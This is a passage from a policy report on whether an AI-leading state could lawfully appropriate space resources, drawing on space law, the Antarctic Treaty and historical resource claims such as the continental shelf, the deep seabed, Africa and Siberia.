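China and Russia both stress non-appropriation, but their positions differ. Russia openly opposes national ownership laws and safety zones. In a 2024 submission to the working group, China's delegation said that non-appropriation applies to extracting and using resources, and asked for rules against depleting them. The submission also describes plans to test using lunar resources around 2028 and to build a research station with partners. SpaceNews interpreted it to mean that China considers resource use lawful under the treaty.

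In April 2026 China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, supported a joint statement expressing concern about national laws that allow the exploitation of space resources. In its own statement that month, China said it had proposed new wording on the balance between free use and non-appropriation, and suggested a system for registering resource activities. Neither this statement nor China's submission rules out a state owning what it extracts. China could therefore still adopt the American reading, which allows such ownership, and would then have the same legal freedom as the United States if it led in AI.

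### Mining one asteroid

Suppose an American company lands on an asteroid, digs out metal and sells it. Under the American reading of space law, this would be lawful if the government had authorised the company and continued to supervise it. Russia could call it appropriation. Few other states would have much reason to complain, because the company would be using one asteroid out of more than a million known. The duty to consult would arise only if the company's work might interfere with somebody else's.

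A harder case is a company that mines an asteroid until nothing is left. It would own all the material without ever having claimed the asteroid itself. Some lawyers answer that a rock small enough to move is not a celestial body in the treaty's sense. That may be reasonable for a boulder 20 metres across, but it would not cover the largest asteroids. The distinction between a body and the material removed from it sets no obvious limit on how much a company can remove, though the disputed UN clause against destroying a celestial body would set one.

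### Occupying the best sites at the lunar south pole

A state could lawfully build a single base on a sunlit ridge. It could use the site, own the buildings and keep jurisdiction over them. Other states could visit and cross the surrounding ground, but the first state would keep the site itself for as long as it stayed.

A state might also have a lawful reason to keep others at a distance. In a 2016 thought experiment by Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, a state puts a solar telescope for research on one of the Moon's "peaks of eternal light", the polar high points that are in sunlight almost all the time. The telescope works only if nobody disturbs it, so a visit to the peak would be harmful interference, and the state has in effect taken the peak without claiming it.

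Safety zones could extend this effect, because a few large ones could cover much of the most useful ground. A zone with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres. One with a radius of ten kilometres covers 314, nearly the area of Shackleton, a crater about 21 km across at the Moon's south pole.

A rival would have a better legal case here than over an asteroid, because it could point to a particular place it could not use. A chain of bases and zones that kept others off most of the good ridges would probably violate the right of free access, and Article II expressly bans appropriation by occupation. A violation would be hard to prove if each zone had a plausible technical justification. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the process for registering spacecraft does not cover surface equipment, such as mining machines. This leaves few ways to resolve territorial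 disputes, which in the worst case could escalate into military conflict. China's submission said that resource activities would probably concentrate in particular areas of the Moon.

### Building a swarm of solar collectors

Collecting sunlight looks like the least controversial way to use space. Nearly every satellite does it, and no government has called it appropriation. This may suggest that a state could legally build a whole Dyson swarm today.

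States disagree about whether sunlight is a space resource. The July 2025 draft of the UN principles would exclude solar energy and orbits from the definition, but that wording is in brackets because states have not settled it. China is content to leave both to other frameworks, while Russia wants a definition that includes orbits, energy and radiation. If the exclusion stays in the text, the principles will cover ice and rock but not solar energy, which is by far the largest resource in the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty would still apply to solar energy.

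A swarm would face three legal problems under that treaty, one of which is its raw material. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes Mercury apart, which would deny other states free access to all areas of the planet. Using up a planet also seems hard to distinguish from appropriating it "by means of use". Building the swarm from asteroids would be easier to defend legally, at least until the builder had used a large part of the supply.

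Article II applies to outer space as well as celestial bodies, so a swarm that permanently filled the best orbits near the Sun could count as occupation. States have not agreed how many collectors would amount to occupation.

Finally, the collectors would cast shade. If they were spread evenly around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, and caught a thousandth of its light, Earth would lose about 0.1 percent of its sunlight, roughly as much as sunlight varies over the 11-year solar cycle. If they caught one percent, Earth would eventually cool by nearly 2°C. The builder could avoid this by leaving gaps for Earth's light, but might still shade other states' collectors farther out. It would have to consult those states about the interference but would not need their consent.

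The claim that a swarm is wholly legal is therefore wrong, or at least far too broad. Launching the first collectors from Earth would be lawful on almost any reading, but dismantling Mercury would almost certainly be unlawful. Between the two, a state could build an enormous industry without crossing any legal line that its rivals could identify. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends developing norms for small uses of space that would still work well for very large ones. He also notes that the treaty's repeated phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" makes the other bodies sound like an afterthought, although they hold vastly more resources.

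### What law can do without an enforcer

The Outer Space Treaty has no court, inspectors or penalties of its own. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them, and the AI-leading state would probably be one of those three.

Law could still affect what a leading state gained and how others responded. Investors and foreign buyers want to know that a seller owns its metal. A state injured by a breach may also take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement, but it may not lawfully go to war over the breach. The UN Charter, which Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies to space, permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Even an open declaration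 of sovereignty over the Moon would not by itself make a war on Earth lawful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other states would be more likely to intervene if a grab were clearly illegal. Their argument doesn't depend on the intervention itself being lawful. It is plausible because each rival would prefer that someone else confront the leader, and an obvious breach would give them all a reason to act at the same time. If the breach were unclear, they could be left arguing about it while the leader's industry grew. But the argument is untested in space, where no state has yet attempted a grab.

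A leader could try to avoid a breach by withdrawing from the treaty, which requires a year's notice. The faster the leader's industry grew, the less useful that warning would be to other states. An industry that doubled every year would be twice as large when the withdrawal took effect, while one that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large. But withdrawing would reveal the leader's intentions and give up the treaty's protection for its own equipment. Many lawyers also regard non-appropriation as customary law, which would still bind a state that had left the treaty.

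Reinterpreting the treaty would be easier than withdrawing from it, since reinterpretation requires no notice and sets no date by which rivals must decide what to do. The leader could stay in the treaty and describe each new mine, base and collector as permitted use. Its rivals could not impose a stricter rule on it, because under Article XV an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Sandler also considers amendment politically unrealistic. A clear violation could prompt intervention in time only if states had agreed on a measurable limit, such as a share of the polar ridges, and the future leader had accepted that limit before it knew how much it was giving up.

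## Why has Antarctica stayed peaceful, and would its terms work in space?

Antarctica is the closest precedent for limiting what states may do in a vast unowned place before anyone can profit from it. Seven states claim parts of the continent, most other states recognise none of those claims, and a dispute over them led to gunfire in 1952. No armed clash has occurred there since the Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961.

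The Antarctic Treaty was also a model for space law. President Eisenhower suggested in 1960 that its terms might be applied to outer space, and the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* traces some provisions of the Outer Space Treaty to it. Both treaties aimed to prevent "a new form of colonial competition".

### From rival claims to a treaty

Britain made the first claim in Antarctica in 1908. By the 1940s New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina had made claims too. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the part nearest South America. During the Second World War, Britain secretly sent an expedition to set up bases there. In 1947 Britain protested against Argentine bases there and offered to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina declined.

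On 1 February 1952, a British party landed at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, to re-establish a base. Argentine soldiers fired over their heads and forced them back onto their ship. According to Hansard (1952), the record of the British Parliament, Argentina immediately said that its commander had acted in error and that it had corrected his orders. The governor of the Falkland Islands then went to Hope Bay in a frigate, and the British re-established their base without further trouble. Argentina's formal reply, reported in Hansard in March, restated its claim but confirmed the new orders. Neither government had conceded anything or thought the bay worth a war. A year later, Britain dismantled Argentine and Chilean installations on nearby Deception Island.

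The United States considered making a claim for two decades, while officially recognising nobody else's. Muntean (2025), in *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*, describes how the country kept that option open. In 1938 the secretary of state advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth to claim new land for the United States as a private citizen, but refused to put the advice in writing. After the Second World War, the US Navy sent the largest expedition yet to Antarctica, partly to strengthen a possible claim.

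In 1958, Eisenhower gave up the idea of claiming part of Antarctica because he decided that free access to the whole continent served American interests better. A claim would also have offended any allies that already claimed the same land. Against the advice of his military chiefs, he invited the Soviet Union to the treaty talks because it already had people in Antarctica and would not leave if excluded.

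In 1948 most of the claimants rejected an American proposal for joint management, but ten years later they agreed to negotiate. By then their scientists had worked alongside those of both superpowers during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme in 1957–58. The United States had also adopted a suggestion by Julio Escudero of Chile to freeze the claims instead of settling them. Twelve states signed the treaty in December 1959.

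### How the freeze works

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) preserves every state's legal position on territorial claims and prevents any state from improving it. A claimant keeps its claim, a state with grounds for a future claim keeps those grounds, and a state that recognises nobody's claim can continue to do so. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

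Before the treaty, ten more Argentine stations on the Peninsula might have strengthened Argentina's claim, giving Britain a reason to build its own or remove Argentina's. Under Article IV, the new stations would have no effect on ownership, so Britain could ignore them. The treaty removed much of the reason for the clash at Hope Bay, though it left ownership of the area unsettled.

A state can operate in Antarctica without claiming territory. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the territorial claims meet, since the 1950s without making a claim there or asking any claimant's permission. Presence still brings influence, because a state that joins the treaty later gets a vote at its meetings only if it does substantial research in Antarctica. A 1996 White House report that Muntean quotes gives this influence as a reason for staying at the Pole all year.

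The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support research. To check compliance, any state with a vote can send observers to any station at any time. States have carried out more than 60 surprise inspections and found no breach of the military ban, although many stations have never had an inspection. On the Moon, by contrast, visitors to an installation must give reasonable notice.

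Leaving the Antarctic Treaty is much slower than leaving the Outer Space Treaty, which requires only a year's notice. Under Article XII, a state may give notice only if an amendment approved by a review conference has gone two years without taking effect. Withdrawal then takes another two years.

### From regulated mining to a ban

The 1959 treaty had no rules on minerals. In 1972 its members began to worry that somebody might drill for oil, and in 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under common rules. It never entered into force, because France and Australia announced the next year that they would not ratify it.

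In 1991 the members adopted the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The United States was the last to agree because it wanted the ban to have an expiry date.

The mining ban has no time limit. In 2048, only the procedure for amending it will change. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the belief that the ban expires that year a common misconception. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015), for example, describes the ban as essentially a 50-year moratorium.

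Until then, any change needs the agreement of every state with a vote. From 2048, any of those states can call a conference to review the protocol. The text, reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, sets three conditions for lifting the ban:

- A majority of all parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the states that had a vote in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the states that have a vote at the time must ratify it, including every state that had one in 1991.
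- Binding rules on mining must already be in force.

The second condition gives 26 states a veto, including the United States, Russia and China. But if the conference adopts a change and it does not take effect within three years, any party may leave the protocol on two years' notice. A state that wanted to mine would therefore first have to win the vote, and could then be free of the ban about five years later.

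### Strains up to 2026

Russia has done the most to raise doubts about the mining ban. Its state-owned ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica with sound waves, a method oil companies use to look for deposits. A British parliamentary inquiry, reported by the South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2025), put the potential oil and gas at 70 billion tonnes. That figure comes from surveys, and nobody has drilled to check it. The inquiry found that the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban. Daily Maverick also quotes a 2020 Russian government order that lists forecasting Antarctica's mineral potential among the aims of Russia's Antarctic research. In June 2026 the newspaper reported evidence that the ship had hidden its location, in a story allAfrica republished as *Hold My Vodka* (2026).

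Russia denies that it is prospecting. The denial is hard to disprove because the Madrid Protocol does not define "scientific research", as the Wilson Center points out, and the same survey can serve a geologist or an oil company.

China's growing network of stations raises a similar problem. According to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, analysts have warned that satellite equipment at the new Qinling station could also collect intelligence on Australia and New Zealand. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that in March 2025 China and Russia announced plans for new stations near each other in Marie Byrd Land, a large unclaimed area. Muntean thinks surprise inspections are the best answer to such worries. American officials made one in January 2026, visiting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. It was their sixteenth, according to Muntean's *The United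 States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026).

The treaty's members struggle to agree on anything new, because any of the 29 with a vote can block a decision. At Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia opposed special protection for emperor penguins, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records that members also failed to agree on giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Türkiye.

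The separate commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean is working less well. In October 2026 it failed for the tenth year in a row to create a new marine reserve, as Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. China and Russia had earlier blocked the renewal of a conservation measure for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that this led to the region's largest krill catch in decades.

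None of this has led to violence or to a new territorial claim. The unanimity rule that lets one state block a new reserve also protects the mining ban, because no state can repeal the ban without everyone else's consent. In 2023 the members, including Russia and China, reaffirmed the ban in a resolution printed in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* (2023).

### Why the peace has held

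Antarctica may have stayed peaceful because it has offered little worth fighting over. Its minerals lie under thick ice or stormy seas, and *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of how the treaty's members make decisions, notes that much of the continent's value is still latent. The history of its wildlife supports this explanation. Sealers and whalers took the animals they could sell until few were left, and today the worst deadlock is over fishing, the industry that already takes a resource from the region.

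The Moon is in a similar position now, since nobody can yet mine it at a profit. But if an AI-leading state had an industry there that doubled every year, the Moon would soon be valuable enough to fight over. Robots that could work on the Moon might also make mining in Antarctica cheap, so the Madrid Protocol could be tested before space law is.

No state could have taken all of Antarctica. The United States has had by far the largest presence, with 1,399 beds in its stations in 2017, compared with 601 for Argentina and 335 for Russia. But all countries together have only about 5,000 people there at the height of summer, on a continent as big as the United States and Mexico combined. All their food and fuel comes from outside. American supplies pass through New Zealand and Chile, which both have Antarctic claims and might stop helping if the United States made one.

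An AI leader in space might face neither limit. Self-copying machines would not need more supplies from Earth each time their number doubled. The leader could also launch the first of them from its own territory, so rivals could not block its access the way they could by closing a port.

Both superpowers also wanted to keep access to the entire continent. If either had claimed one part, other countries might have shut it out of the rest. A state that could reach every good site in space before its rivals would get much less from a promise of free access. The rivals would want that promise more, but they would have little to offer in return.

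This changes if neither side is sure it will lead. American and Chinese AI models have been only months apart, so each government has some reason to fear coming second and to want a guarantee of access. That reason would disappear once one of them was clearly ahead.

Timing helped as well. When states banned Antarctic mining in 1991, no company was mining there. Nobody is mining in space yet either, but several governments have already passed laws that let companies own what they extract, and investors are funding plans based on those laws. Antarctica's penguins and whales also gave voters in many countries a reason to support a ban, and it would be harder to interest them in protecting an asteroid.

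All four conditions held in Antarctica at once, so its history cannot show how much each mattered. There is some evidence that the treaty itself helped keep the peace. In 1982 Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, which lie north of the treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south, but their overlapping claims south of that line stayed frozen. The comparison is imperfect because people live in the Falklands, which gave both governments more reason to fight there.

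### What a freeze could do in space

The Outer Space Treaty already forbids territorial claims, but Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty could be a useful model for rules on bases, mines and safety zones. States could agree that none of these creates a lasting right to its site, however long it stays. Governments would then have less reason to hurry to occupy the Moon's sunlit ridges before they had a use for them. Inspections without notice would also make it harder to hide what a factory was producing.

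But a freeze on territorial claims would affect only who owns the ground, and an AI leader would hardly need to own it. It could accept Article IV in full and still outgrow its rivals.

Only a limit on extraction would prevent that, and the Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent of the Madrid Protocol's mining ban. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several possible limits, from an outright ban on using space resources to a rule that states need UN approval first. They think such a clause might get into a new treaty without much opposition because so few people are paying attention to the issue.

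This has little support. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) finds that only a minority of policy and legal scholars favour even a freeze on territorial claims, and that the more common complaint is that the present treaty does too little for commerce. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* rules out a ban on commercial activity because it could delay human exploration. A ban would also delay any benefits space industry might bring to everyone else.

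The Antarctic precedent is therefore a good argument for freezing claims early, while states are unsure who would gain from them and have little to give up. But it is poor evidence that a state able to take everything would hold back. The closest case is the United States in 1958, when it was the richest country in the world and could have made a large claim. It gave up only a share of a continent it could barely have occupied, and in return it kept access to all the rest.

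## What happened when states claimed other unowned resources?

States froze their claims in Antarctica before anyone could profit from the continent. More often, states have claimed a resource as soon as they could use it, and rivals have had to decide how to react. Rivals faced that decision over the seabed near the coasts, the deep seabed, Africa and Siberia. People already lived in Africa and Siberia, so only the states that took those places considered them unowned.

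### The continental shelf

The continental shelf is the shallow seabed between the coast and the point where the ocean floor drops away. In September 1945, when the United States had roughly half of the world's industrial output, President Harry Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the American shelf. His *Policy of the United States with Respect to the Natural Resources* described them as "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control".

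Truman limited the claim in ways that made it easier to accept. The water above the shelf remained high seas, where any ship could sail. Where the shelf reached another country's coast, the two governments would agree on a boundary. Truman also argued, for example, that a shelf is an extension of the land and that drilling needs support from the shore. His reasons applied to every country with a coast, so a government that disliked the American claim could make the same one.

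Many states made their own claims after Truman claimed the minerals of the US continental shelf. Mexico did so a month later, and ABILA (1950), the American Branch of the International Law Association, lists claims by Argentina in 1946 and by Chile and Peru in 1947. Dunlap (2021), in *Truman proclamations*, describes a chain reaction around the world. He also calls Truman's claim to shelf minerals the first by any coastal state, although ABILA's list includes an Argentine decree from January 1944.

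Some later claims went much further than Truman's. Chile and Peru have narrow continental shelves, so they claimed the sea itself, including the fish, out to 200 nautical miles. The United States protested in 1948. In 1954 Peru seized a whaling fleet belonging to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and fined it $3 million. Peru and Ecuador also seized American tuna boats for years, and Washington responded mainly by reimbursing the owners for their fines.

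The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned these claims into a general rule. Every coastal state may have an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 km) from its coast. The state alone controls the fish and minerals there, but foreign ships may pass through. Such zones now cover more than a third of the ocean, while landlocked states gained almost nothing. The United States never joined the convention, but in 1983 it declared its own zone, which is among the world's largest.

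According to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Issue an Extended Continental Shelf Proclamation*, no country had challenged anything the United States had done about its continental shelf between 1945 and the paper's publication. China did so in April 2025, when it said that American mining on the "so-called 'extended continental shelf'", the part beyond 200 miles, would break international law, as E&E News' *China lashes out at Trump's deep-sea mining order* reports.

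### The Cod Wars

The 200-mile zones caused the most trouble where foreign boats were already fishing. Iceland extended its fishing limit to 12 miles in 1958, 50 miles in 1972 and 200 miles in 1975. Each time, British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit and the Royal Navy protected them. In the 1970s, Icelandic patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, and ships from the two sides rammed each other. In 1973, an Icelandic engineer died of electrocution while repairing damage from a collision.

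Britain had by far the stronger navy, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally shut British boats out of the 50-mile zone. Britain still gave way each time. Fish made up most of Iceland's exports, and Iceland could threaten to close a NATO base that the United States used to track Soviet submarines. After backing down in June 1976, Britain declared its own 200-mile fishing zone, starting in January 1977.

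Iceland's success against Britain in the Cod Wars shows that the stronger state does not always win a dispute over resources. Iceland cared more about the outcome, and the United States, Britain's most important ally, needed its military base at Keflavik in Iceland. Britain and Iceland also both belonged to NATO, which made a real war very unlikely.

Unlike Iceland's fishing claims, an AI-leading state's early claim to lunar ice or asteroid metal would not take away anyone's existing business, because nobody yet earns a living from either. The longer the state waited, the more rivals might come to depend on the same sites.

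### The deep seabed

The middle of the ocean is too far from any coast for a state to make a claim like Truman's. Parts of its floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known area is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that technologically advanced countries might divide the deep seabed among themselves. He proposed making it the common heritage of mankind, an idea later used in the Moon Agreement.

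The 1982 convention adopted Pardo's proposal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim sovereignty over the international seabed or its resources, and that states must share the economic benefits equitably. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, grants contracts and writes the rules. It has 172 member states, plus the European Union and a few others.

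The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982 because the Reagan administration objected to production limits and to a rule that could have forced mining companies to share their technology. Governments removed the most contentious terms in 1994, but the US Senate has never approved the convention. American companies can instead apply for permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Congress intended this law to be temporary, until an international system was ready (Fieseler, *Trump's push to mine deep-sea battery metals draws ire from allies*).

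Like the 2015 American law on space resources, the 1980 act lets companies take minerals while disclaiming sovereignty over the place they come from. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan passed similar laws in the 1980s and agreed with the United States not to license overlapping sites. All four later joined the convention, which left the United States without partners. The Artemis Accords could weaken in the same way if their signatories came to prefer a wider agreement.

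In April 2025 President Trump revived the 1980 act with an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), which directed officials to speed up permits for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. One stated aim was to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. The order also called for a report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible.

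Five days later, The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied through its American subsidiary for two exploration licences and a permit for commercial mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals*. Another of the company's subsidiaries already had an exploration contract with the Authority for some of the same seabed.

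AFP's *China says US deep-sea mining plan 'violates international law'* (2025) reports that China objected the day after the order. At the Authority's meeting that July, Brazil and Panama publicly sided with China. France, an American ally, objected to how much the United States might gain. Its envoy asked whether other countries wanted to see American output rise by $300 billion over ten years against their will. Even if that increase all came in one year, it would be only about one percent of the American economy.

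The dispute has stayed in meetings and courts. Fieseler reports that other countries could sue The Metals Company in their own courts, and that a Japanese refining company was reconsidering its plan to process the nodules. If many buyers and refiners refused the metal, an American permit would be worth much less.

The Authority has been cautious. It opened an inquiry into the company in 2025, and in July 2026 an international tribunal ruled that the inquiry could continue if it respected the company's right to a fair process. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority's council extended the exploration contract of the company's subsidiary by five years that same month, because the subsidiary had met the formal criteria. Members unanimously defended the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining but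 again failed to finish the rules they have been working on since 2014. By then, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause on mining.

The American process has moved faster. NOAA (2026), the US ocean agency that issues the permits, announced in August 2026 that the application met all its information requirements. Two conservation groups sued in September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency had withheld documents that the public had a right to see. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company said in November it expected a decision by mid-December.

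The United States also awarded its first deep-sea mining leases that month, off American Samoa. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). A court had ruled against the process days earlier (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). Because these leases are in American waters, foreign governments have much weaker grounds for objecting to them than to mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

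A country that mines on its own takes legal risks even if it is outside the convention. The lawyer Duncan Currie (2025) told Congress that the convention is a package of rights, including freedom of navigation and control over coastal zones, and that mining outside it could damage American interests in the rest. He also doubts that the United States is exempt from the mining rules, because it has taken part in the Authority's meetings for years instead of consistently rejecting the Authority's role. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, adds that a country outside the convention still has a duty under customary law to prevent pollution. Clouds of sediment from a mine will drift beyond any licensed area.

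An AI leader that rejected the non-appropriation rule would have a similar problem, since it would still want the Outer Space Treaty to protect its own spacecraft. But the seabed is a weak test of how rivals would react, because nobody has mined it commercially and its metals would not make any country dominant.

### The partition of Africa

European states ruled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. They had steamships, quinine against malaria and much better guns than the people whose land they took. Britain and France took the most, but Germany, Belgium, Portugal, Italy and Spain also got colonies.

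From November 1884 to February 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for Africa. No African state took part. Under the resulting General Act, a state that took a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and have enough authority there to protect existing rights. The rule did not cover the interior. European governments drew most of the continent's borders in later deals with one another, although people often suppose that the delegates divided it up in Berlin.

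States that gave something up in these deals often got something in return. In 1890 Germany accepted British control of Zanzibar, and Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland. In 1911 Germany let France take control of Morocco in return for about 275,000 square kilometres of the French Congo.

The most dangerous confrontation came in 1898 at Fashoda, on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived in July with fewer than 200 men, after crossing Africa from the Atlantic to claim the area for France. Britain wanted the whole river because Egypt, which it occupied, depended on the water. General Herbert Kitchener came up the Nile in September with five gunboats and about 1,500 men.

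The two officers agreed not to fight and left the matter to their governments. Britain readied its fleet. France had a weaker navy and a political crisis at home, and Germany was a more pressing concern than the Nile. In November it ordered Marchand to leave. The next March the two countries agreed on a border along the watershed between the Nile and the Congo.

Africans suffered most from the partition. Kitchener's army killed more than 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman in a single morning, just over two weeks before he reached Fashoda. In what is now Namibia, German forces killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people between 1904 and 1908. In the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, millions of people may have died from forced labour, killings and disease, though nobody took a census that could settle the number.

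Historians disagree about how far colonial rivalry helped cause the First World War. Lenin argued in 1917 that the war was a fight among capitalist powers to redivide the world. The German historian Fritz Fischer also stressed German ambition, citing the country's 1914 war aims, which included a larger African empire. But the alliances of 1914 do not fit a simple colonial explanation. Britain fought beside its two main imperial rivals, France and Russia, after settling its disputes with them in 1904 and 1907. Niall Ferguson, in *The Pity of War* (1998), argues that Britain made these settlements because France and Russia could do its empire the most harm.

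Christopher Clark describes a less direct connection in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). Italy seized Libya from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, the Balkan states took advantage of Ottoman weakness to attack the next year, and the resulting instability helped bring on the crisis of 1914. This is more convincing than Lenin's account because it explains why the war started in the Balkans. It also suggests that seizing territory can lead to war years later between states that had little interest in that territory.

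### Russia's expansion

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia as their example of a temporary advantage that became permanent. Their Forethought paper says Russia's territory grew 50-fold from the mid-1500s to 1900, but that figure does not fit those dates. According to the historian Richard Pipes, the state ruled from Moscow covered 430,000 square kilometres in 1462 and 2.8 million in 1533. The empire covered about 22 million in 1900, roughly 50 times the area in 1462 but only eight times the area in 1533.

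Of these cases, Siberia best fits their argument. Several hundred Cossacks, frontier soldiers with firearms, crossed the Ural Mountains in the early 1580s and defeated the local khan. Others reached the Pacific in 1639, building forts along the rivers and forcing local people to pay tribute in furs. Violence and smallpox killed many of the inhabitants. China was the only major power near enough to interfere.

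China resisted Russia's expansion into the Amur valley. Its army twice besieged a Russian fort on the river in the 1680s, and in 1689 Russia agreed to leave the valley. Russia came back in 1858 and 1860, when a huge rebellion and a war against Britain and France had weakened China, and obtained about a million square kilometres by treaty, almost without fighting.

Russia's expansion towards stronger neighbours was much less peaceful. Russia fought Sweden for 21 years to secure territory on the Baltic. Britain and France went to war in the 1850s to stop Russia from putting pressure on the Ottoman Empire, and Japan went to war in 1904 to stop it in Korea and Manchuria. Russia took much of Poland without fighting another great power, but only because Prussia and Austria took shares too.

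Russia still has Siberia and most of the land it took from China in 1858 and 1860. In 1991 it lost about a quarter of the Soviet Union's territory, mostly places where other nations were the majority. European states lost nearly all of Africa within about 80 years for a similar reason. A state that sent machines to the Moon would face no local population demanding independence, so its gains in space might last longer than most empires have.

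### How far the pattern extends to space

| Case | Who led | What they claimed | How rivals answered | War between major powers | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal waters and seabed | United States, from 1945 | Resources, without sovereignty over the water | Made similar or larger claims | None | Every coastal state |
| Deep seabed | United States, from 2025 | A right to extract, so far unused | Protests and legal action | None | Nobody |
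| Africa | Britain and France | Sovereignty, backed by occupation | Made their own claims and traded territory | None directly; Fashoda came close | African states |
| Siberia | Russia | Occupation and tribute, then sovereignty | China fought back; others were too far away | Border fighting with China | Russia |

Rivals usually tolerated a claim when they could make a similar one or got something in return. In space, rivals could make similar claims only if the leader's industry grew slowly enough to leave them a large share, so the precedents are less reassuring the more the leader gains.

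Rivals also had time to respond. The 1982 convention came 37 years after Truman's proclamation, and the Cossacks took almost 60 years to cross Siberia. An industrial explosion might leave governments only a few years, or even months, to draw boundaries and agree on compensation.

Few of these gains threatened another major power's survival. The Soviet Union could tolerate American oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico, and France remained a great power after it left Fashoda. A state that controlled most of the Sun's energy could dominate every other state, so rivals would have more reason to fight than they did over any of these resources.

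In Africa and Siberia, the colonizing states had a technological advantage mainly over the inhabitants. Rival empires had similar weapons, so each had reason to bargain. Space has no inhabitants to conquer, which removes the cause of the worst violence in both places. But an AI leader's advantage would be over its rivals, so it would have less need to bargain with them.

The choice of cases also makes peaceful expansion look more common than it was. Britain and France both claimed the Ohio Valley in the 1750s, although Native Americans lived there and few British or French colonists did. A skirmish there in 1754 grew into the Seven Years' War, which the two empires fought in Europe, North America and India.

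The Atacama Desert, on South America's Pacific coast, was closer to empty. Its boundaries mattered little until companies began to mine its nitrates for fertiliser and explosives. In 1878 Bolivia raised the tax on a Chilean company there, and Chile sent troops the next year. In the war that followed, Chile took Bolivia's entire coast and Peru's richest nitrate province, and it still holds both.

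## Could a claim be built up in small steps?

Britain and France went to war over the Ohio Valley, and Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over the Atacama, after one side made a move that another would not accept. A more patient state might try to take such land in pieces, each too small to be worth a war. An AI-leading state could try this in space, starting with a survey of the Moon and ending with an industry that builds more of itself.

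### Slices and finished facts

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains salami tactics with the example of a child whose parent has told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he starts to wade, and soon his parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single move was much worse than the one his parent had just allowed.

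A state that uses salami tactics makes a large gain through a series of small moves. Each move is usually a fait accompli, a gain the state takes without its rival's consent, leaving the rival to accept the loss or escalate. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman uses robbery to distinguish a fait accompli from brute force and coercion. A robber who kills the owner and takes the wallet uses brute force. One who threatens to shoot unless the owner hands it over uses coercion. A thief who snatches the wallet and hopes the owner will accept the loss attempts a fait accompli.

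A state has to decide whether seizing a reef or a ridge is worth the risk of war. After the seizure, its rival has to decide whether taking the territory back is worth that risk, and any war would begin with the rival's attack.

### How often small grabs succeed

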